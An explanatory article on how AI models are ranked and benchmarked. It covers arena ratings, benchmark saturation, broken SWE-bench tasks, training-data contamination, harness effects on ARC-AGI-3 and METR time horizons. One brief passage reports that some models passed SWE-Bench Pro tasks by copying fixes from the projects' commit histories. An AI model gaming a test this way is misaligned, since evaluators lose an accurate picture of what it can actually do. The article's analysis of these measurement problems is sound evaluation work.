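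Chatbot Arena started with Elo but switched to the Bradley-Terry model, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula for P but calculates all the ratings together, choosing the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, so the order of the votes has no effect.

Ratings can compare two models that voters never compared directly. If A gets 60% of the votes against B, and B gets 60% against C, each gap is about 70 points. A is then about 141 points above C, which predicts that A would get 69% of the votes against C. The prediction fails if preferences are circular, such as when voters prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. StarSkirmish reduced this problem by switching from Elo to a fixed set of opponents.

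### What a lead means for a user

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) gives two ratings from the image arena of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. As of September, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points and Google's Nano Banana 2 had 1,254. The gap is 85 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−85/400)) ≈ 0.62

Someone who gave 100 prompts to both models would therefore prefer Nano Banana 2's picture about 38 times. GPT Image 2 was clearly better on average but cost about three times as much, at $211 per 1,000 pictures compared with $67, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. A user who needed one good picture could make three with Nano Banana 2 for the same money and keep the best.

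The second case is much closer. The Decoder reported that the company's video ranking in November 2025 had Runway's Gen-4.5 in first place with 1,247 points, ahead of Google's Veo 3 with 1,226. A 21-point gap means that Gen-4.5 would get about 53% of the votes between the two. Most users would care more about price, speed and sound than about this lead.

Neither percentage measures how much better the winning output was, because a vote for a slightly better picture counts the same as a vote for a far better one.

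### Why ratings differ between sites

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions. Each site therefore has to choose a reference point for its scale. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis fixed one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000.

GPT Image 2 had very different scores in 2026 on Arena (2026), on Artificial Analysis, on LLM Stats (as IBTimes Australia reports) and in BudgetPixel's *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026):

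| Site | Date | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | April | 1,512 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | June 21 | 1,339 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | September 29 | 1,171 | 3 |
| LLM Stats | October | 506 | 1 |
| BudgetPixel | October 12 | 1,577 | 3 |

The highest of these numbers was only enough for third place. The gaps between models also differ from site to site, which a different starting point can't explain. On Arena, GPT Image 2 led Nano Banana 2 by 242 points in April, which corresponds to 80% of the votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, the lead was 84 points in June and 47 in late September, which corresponds to 62% and then 57% of the votes.

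Changes in the prompts, the voters, the other models or the calculation could affect the gap between two models' scores. In June, Artificial Analysis scored both GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 at 1,265. By September 29, their scores were 85 points apart.

Scores from a company's own ranking can't be meaningfully compared with scores from Arena. Black Forest Labs' tests put its FLUX 3 Video first with 1,135 points, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and others, according to The Decoder. On Arena, Seedance 2.0 had 1,460 points, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports. Putting these two numbers into the formula would give FLUX 3 only 13% of the votes against Seedance 2.0, even though it beat that model in Black Forest Labs' ranking. The company's interest in the result is a separate reason to trust its ranking less than an independent one.

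### Who led Arena from late 2025

Following a single arena is safer. The table uses dated copies of LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) and *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), and of their continuations under the name Arena. The February figures come from OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Some copies list only the developer, but CodeSOTA (2026) identifies the video leader in March as Veo 3.1.

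| Type | Date | Leader | Rating | Runner-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Dec 16, 2025 | OpenAI | 1,264 | Google, 1,235 | LMArena |
| Image | Feb 2026 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,248 | Gemini 3 Pro Image, 1,237 | OpenEnvision Lab |
| Image | Apr 2026 | GPT Image 2 | 1,512 | Nano Banana 2, 1,270 | Arena |
| Image | Jun 3, 2026 | OpenAI | 1,384 | Reve, 1,280 | Arena |
| Image (art prompts only) | Nov 29, 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,422 | GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, 1,418 | Arena |
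| Video | Nov 14, 2025 | Google | 1,382 | Google, 1,379 | LMArena |
| Video | Dec 12, 2025 | Google | 1,383 | Google, 1,374 | LMArena |
| Video | Jan 27, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | 1,370 | Google, 1,366 | Arena |
| Video | Mar 6, 2026 | Google (Veo 3.1) | 1,381 | Google, 1,378 | Arena |
| Video | May 12, 2026 | ByteDance (Seedance 2.0) | 1,457 | Alibaba, 1,435 | Arena |

Older models' ratings can show whether the scale has moved. Between March and May, the rating of Pika's only video model went from 1,011 to 1,009, and Genmo's from 999 to 1,007, so ByteDance's jump to 1,457 was a real gain with voters. It put Seedance 2.0 about 85 points above Google's best model, the same gap as in the image example.

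The image ranking was less stable. OpenAI's leading model lost 128 points between April and June, while Google's best stayed at about 1,270. The June leader was almost certainly still GPT Image 2. *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (钟, 2026), a Chinese news report, also puts it first in August. GPT Image 2's predicted share of votes against Google's best model fell from 80% to 66%, so the record lead announced in its first days was much larger than its later lead.

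### Measuring progress on one day's scale

The best way to compare old and new models is to use ratings that a site calculated together. On September 29, 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed OpenAI's earlier image generators:

| Model | Released | Rating | Predicted wins against the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | 542 | – |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | 776 | 79% |
| GPT Image 1 | Apr 2025 | 1,010 | 79% |
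| GPT Image 1.5 | Dec 2025 | 1,105 | 63% |
| GPT Image 2 | Apr 2026 | 1,171 | 59% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Sep 2026 | 1,195 | 53% |

The shrinking percentages exaggerate a slight slowdown, because OpenAI was also releasing models more often. Ratings rose by 234 points in the 19 months before GPT Image 1, or about 12 a month, and by 185 points in the 17 months after it, or about 11 a month.

The formula predicts that GPT Image 2.5 would win 98% of the time against DALL-E 2. If voters rarely saw the two side by side, this figure is less certain than the others because it depends on a chain of comparisons through other models.

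### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena to test whether people's standards rise as AI improves. They studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

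Individual voters also became stricter, by 1.90 points a month. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people were less satisfied with both answers but still preferred the same one.

This is much better evidence of rising standards than the remarks of researchers and companies. Still, Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share, and had no access to the prompts. They controlled for language and labels of difficulty, but people could have asked harder questions in ways the labels didn't reflect.

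Over the same period, the models improved enough for an average model from August 2024 to score about 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 rating points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so a satisfaction survey would have missed nearly all of that progress.

### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena, Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March that year. Willison notes that the version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena wasn't the one Meta released.

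Choosing the best result from several versions of a model raises the score even if the versions are identical, because some will score higher by chance. After n votes in evenly matched contests, chance typically moves a rating by about 347/√n points, or 6 points after 3,000 votes. The highest rating among 27 identical models would then be about 13 points too high on average. The effect is smaller for real versions because they resemble one another. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

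Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect. Using simulations, they reported in one passage a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is much more plausible.

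Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from chance differences between the scores.

When the versions really differ, the best one may deserve its higher score. Two versions of another model, for example, scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. But a company that submits only one version is still at a disadvantage, and the version voters like best may not be the best at other tasks.

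Developers also have unequal access to the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Training a model on more arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment shows that developers can train for arena-style questions, but not how much this has changed the arena's actual ranking.

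Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena agreed to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It also logged changes to its methods from September 2025, according to LMArena (2025).

### Style, length and too few votes

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. Voters often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so a long, neatly formatted reply may win even if it contains a mistake.

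In August 2024, Arena's operators tested whether style affected the rankings by adding to the Bradley-Terry formula the differences in length and formatting between answers. This lowered GPT-4o mini's rank and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so style had affected the order. The adjustment can overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

The order of models is less certain when they have few votes. In Arena's video ranking of March 2026, a model with 1,198 votes had a margin of error of 27 points, compared with 9 for a model with 33,739. Even the leader's true rank could have been anywhere from first to sixth. Halving a model's margin of error takes about four times as many votes.

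Leaderboards can rank the same models differently because their prompts or voters differ, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that difference. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 ranked first for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis but fourth on Arena. A user with a particular task in mind would learn more from trying their own prompts on the top few models than from the rankings.

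### Professionals comparing AI pictures with photographs

In August 2026, Everypixel, a company that sells access to image generators, had thirteen production professionals compare pictures without knowing their source. They made 863 comparisons across 48 commercial scenes, choosing between photographs and pictures from GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein 9B. When asked which picture looked more plausible as a photograph, they chose the real photograph in 51.7% of comparisons with GPT Image 2, a difference from 50% that was not statistically clear (Rebules, 2026, *Best AI Image Models 2026*).

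Rebules takes the results as a sign that people stop agreeing on which picture is better once the models are good enough. This is plausible because obvious mistakes such as a sixth finger give everyone the same reason to reject a picture, while composition and lighting are matters of taste. But an even split doesn't prove disagreement. If all thirteen professionals preferred the photograph in the same half of the scenes and GPT Image 2 in the other half, the result would be 50% even though they agreed on every scene. To tell the difference, researchers need to have several people judge the same pairs and count how often they agree.

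The test was also small. If the professionals spread their comparisons evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing had about 144 comparisons and a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The true preference for photographs could then be as high as 60%, or GPT Image 2 could be slightly ahead.

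## Why fixed tests stop measuring progress

A mathematics problem usually has a right answer, unlike a vote between two pictures, so benchmarks made of such problems avoid arguments about taste. Anyone with the questions can also run them again on a new model. But the questions stay the same while the models improve, so a benchmark that was almost impossible for models can become almost useless for measuring progress in under two years.

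### From near zero to the ceiling

Test designers usually pick questions that current models get wrong, so the first scores are low. Models can then improve for months with little effect on the score. Once models can solve typical questions, scores climb quickly, then slow down again when only the hardest questions are left.

A simple formula produces this S-shaped curve. If a is a model's ability and d is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

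P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, with another model in place of the question. If all the questions on a test are equally hard, the expected scores are:

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Each step to the right is the same gain in ability, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. But the score rises by 10 points, then 38, 38 and 10. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve flatter.

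Progress can seem to stall near the top of a test's scale, where the same improvement in the odds of success adds fewer percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The same improvement in the odds would have taken a model from 50% to 59%, so part of the slowdown came from the percentage scale.

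The table shows how quickly six difficult tests have moved along this curve. Humanity's Last Exam contains questions written by experts in many academic subjects, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and the September ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Google reported the later scores for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 when it launched Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed FrontierMath, reported the scores for that test.

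| Benchmark | Launch | Best early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | 80.9% (Feb 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | Under 10% | 37.5% (Nov 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | About 3% | 77.1% (Feb 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (Sep 2026, corrected set) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
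| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (Sep 2026, standard harness) |

The later scores for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 predate most 2026 models, so both tests are probably closer to their ceilings now. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, citing a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version of Astra had reached 100%, about eight months after the test's release.

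### How common saturation is

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, that many others never came into wide use, and that scores often rose in unforeseen bursts. Some bursts are to be expected even with steady progress, because the curve of benchmark scores is steep in the middle.

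A newer study looks only at text benchmarks but measures saturation more carefully. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took 60 of them and calculated whether chance could explain the gap between the best and fifth-best models. With s₁ and s₅ for those two scores and n for the number of questions, their index S is:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

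S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. An S near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how SE is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. Dividing by √n gives an S of 0.90, which is very high saturation. Dividing by n gives 0.006, which is very low, because a two-point gap on so many questions is unlikely to be luck. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation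 is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Among those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but some of that result is automatic because the formula for saturation includes the number of questions. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, although they also tended to be newer.

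An early remedy was to keep changing the test. On Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people try to write questions that fool a current model, and other people check that the questions are fair. Researchers then test the next generation of models on questions that the last one got wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable unless researchers also run the older models on the newer questions.

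### Tests that reject correct answers

Some benchmarks stop being useful before models reach 100% because part of the benchmark is broken. A SWE-bench task gives the model a program and a description of a problem that programmers have already fixed. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Those tests come from the original project and were written to check one particular fix, so they may reject other reasonable ones.

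SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to solve this. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too strict. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned.
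- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various problems.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The full number of faulty tasks is probably higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, and tasks whose tests accept wrong answers would seldom be among them.

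If nobody could solve the 82 tasks fairly, a perfect model would score 83.6%. A higher score would suggest that the model knew or guessed requirements missing from the descriptions, or that the engineers had been too pessimistic. A lower score can also include some of the 82 tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the flawed ones. Its score is 80%, but it has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The score therefore understates its performance on the sound tasks and overstates what it could do without inside knowledge.

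Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that performance on SWE-bench Verified had risen to nearly 100%. If that were the share of tasks solved, it would be far above both the 80.9% that OpenAI gives for early 2026 and the implied ceiling. The figure makes more sense as a percentage of human performance, which the AI Index often sets as 100%. If humans solved 83% of the tasks, for example, a model that solved 80.9% would score 97%.

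In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited that test's 731 public tasks too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's software and researchers flagged 200 of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249.

Here the best score was above the implied ceiling. A model that scored 80.3% solved 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of its successes were on broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. This is partly because some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes, which affected about 30 tasks by the lower count and 69 by the engineers' count. That still leaves at least 26 or 36 successes on tasks with other faults. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or known the original fix, or some tasks counted as broken may have been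 workable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

Mathematics tests have errors too. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The Tier 4 scores of 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 therefore come from different sets of problems. But the changes can explain only a little of the rise. The best model at launch had solved two or three problems, and even if it had solved three and all of them had stayed in the smaller set, it would have scored 7%. A few of its right answers may also have been marked wrong, but there would have to be dozens to account for the difference.

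### Answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it because people copy and discuss the questions online, and developers train models on much of the web.

Developers can look for contamination by searching their own training data for the test questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exams. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to test the model, for example by seeing whether it can reproduce material it could only have remembered. OpenAI automated this method for SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. Another model judged how much task-specific detail their replies contained, and a further check made sure that GPT-5, which had seen the answers, hadn't given them away.

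All three models produced details they must have seen before. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and correct fix for one task when given only the task's number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks on which this happened, so the experiment doesn't show how widespread the contamination was.

It can also be hard to separate contamination from ordinary knowledge. In one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks, the tests required a setting called edit_only, but the description didn't. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of Django, the program it was fixing. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too. The score was misleading either way, because most correct fixes would have failed.

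Measuring how much contamination raises scores requires a new test that is equally hard. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set, and compared models' scores on the two. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

The possible inflation depends on how good the model already is. If it would solve a share p of the questions unaided, and it has memorised a random share m of them, its score is:

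score = p + m × (1 − p)

Memorising 10% of the answers would raise a model's score from 20% to 28%, or from 90% to 91%. Without credit for all 31 suspicious tasks, GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified would be 6.2 points lower. That is enough to change its place in a close ranking, but far too little to explain the rise in scores since 2024.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a harness changing a score. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same levels.

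ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that, as a result, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from the record of moves and its own brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

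OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI wanted its model to look good, but the explanation is convincing because OpenAI had trained Sol to use its earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results from both kinds of harness. The provider harness used the memory features that OpenAI had designed for Astra:

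| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and the small differences between the top five rows show no pattern. With the standard harness, it mattered a lot, but Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it wrote more of its reasoning in the notes that the harness kept.

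According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 55 points came from changing the model in the standard harness and 37 from then changing the harness. This split depends on which is changed first. In the July experiment, a similar harness raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, so the better model gained more from better memory, at least in points.

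The two harnesses involve the same trade-off as in StarSkirmish, so neither score is the true one. ARC Prize thinks that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. The best result cost about $18,800 in the provider harness, compared with $26,100 in the standard one. It would be a mistake to pair the score from one harness with the cost from the other.

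Comparisons with people also need care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. These can both be true because the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. About half of those people used more actions, and people who didn't finish are excluded from the median. At its highest setting in the provider harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. On those levels it was more efficient than a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the average tester.

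Other companies can use the same approach. TNW reports that, with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Better software around a model can therefore let it complete a benchmark even though the model hasn't changed.

### Aiming at the test

Developers can also prepare for a benchmark without seeing its questions. If they know it consists of short puzzle games, they can train a model on thousands of similar games. The model gets better at such games, but its score becomes a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. McPheeters suspected something like this when StarSkirmish ranked models differently from a popular index, although he compared only nine models.

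Another way to raise a score is to keep the best of several test runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean running a test under different conditions until the score improves. This has the same effect as private testing on Arena. If results typically vary by two points from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average.

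According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the details of the run. A specialist at the data company Snorkel AI agreed that numbers often shift just before a launch, and some of the changes favoured rivals, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI was selecting results. Even so, the changes show that a difference of a few points in a company's launch table is weak evidence that one model is better.

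### What the name promises

A benchmark can have sound questions, no contamination and a fair harness and still not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A spelling test has little construct validity as a test of writing, however careful the marking.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Many were presented as tests of broad abilities such as reasoning, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of those abilities. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference from luck.

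High scores on hard questions can also hide failures on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but on average they succeeded consistently across a family only 85.8% of the time.

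Simple probability predicts most of that drop. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would get all four right 89% of the time. But Kelly and colleagues found that the remaining wrong answers were concentrated in visual perception (73%), where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols.

Tests of real work show a similar gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its own combined index of benchmarks. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about accounting or nursing. But the tasks test whether models that answer questions well can also do a job, which readers of benchmark scores usually have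 to guess.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result on its own test a major advance, but says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither.

### What benchmarks still do well

A test isn't always at fault when models reach its ceiling. If every new model gets 99% on a sound test of school arithmetic, the natural conclusion is that these models can do school arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues likewise treat saturation as neutral in itself.

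Flawed benchmarks can still rank models correctly. A task that nobody can solve lowers every score equally, so the order stays the same. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that had done best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones. Years of work on one public test had inflated the scores, but the models had still improved. Rankings are less reliable when a flaw affects models unequally, as contamination and harnesses often do.

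Hidden questions help with contamination, but saturation is a separate problem, because a model can reach the ceiling of a secret test without having seen its questions. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although this result is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

Keeping a test's questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. That may be part of why errors lasted so long in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private. OpenAI now favours tests with privately written tasks and trained human graders, such as its own GDPval, which covers professional work. Human graders can accept a good answer that the test's author never thought of, but they are slow and expensive.

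Regularly replacing the questions deals with both contamination and saturation, if the organisers also run some older models on each new set. The organisers have to do this before developers withdraw those models, often within a year or two.

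## How time horizons and combined indices extend the scale

Two newer measures can track progress for longer than a single benchmark can. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

### Timing people, then testing models

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method works like this:

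1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.
2. A model attempts each task several times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
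3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

With t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and b for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as for benchmark scores, with difficulty measured by the time a task takes humans. Because the curve uses the logarithm of that time, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

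METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

b = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) ≈ 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

That is enough to predict success at any length:

| Human time | 1 min | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 8 h | 20 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 96% | 80% | 50% | 43% | 30% |

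The curve of predicted success against task length is very flat. An eight-hour task is two-thirds longer than the 50% horizon, but its predicted success rate is only seven percentage points lower.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

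### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in the software that fits the curves, which had made them all slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month. The values from before and after it don't quite belong in one series:

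| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | Before |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Mar 2026 (tested) | At least 16 h | After |

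A 20% correction is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours and with the uncertainty in each value. For example, METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to over 12 hours.

The speed of the rise depends much more on the starting year. METR published these doubling times in January, before the correction:

| Models from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
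|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

For the first row, METR had to keep the old values for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the new tasks make progress look faster even though the models were largely the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Both changes made the trend line steeper.

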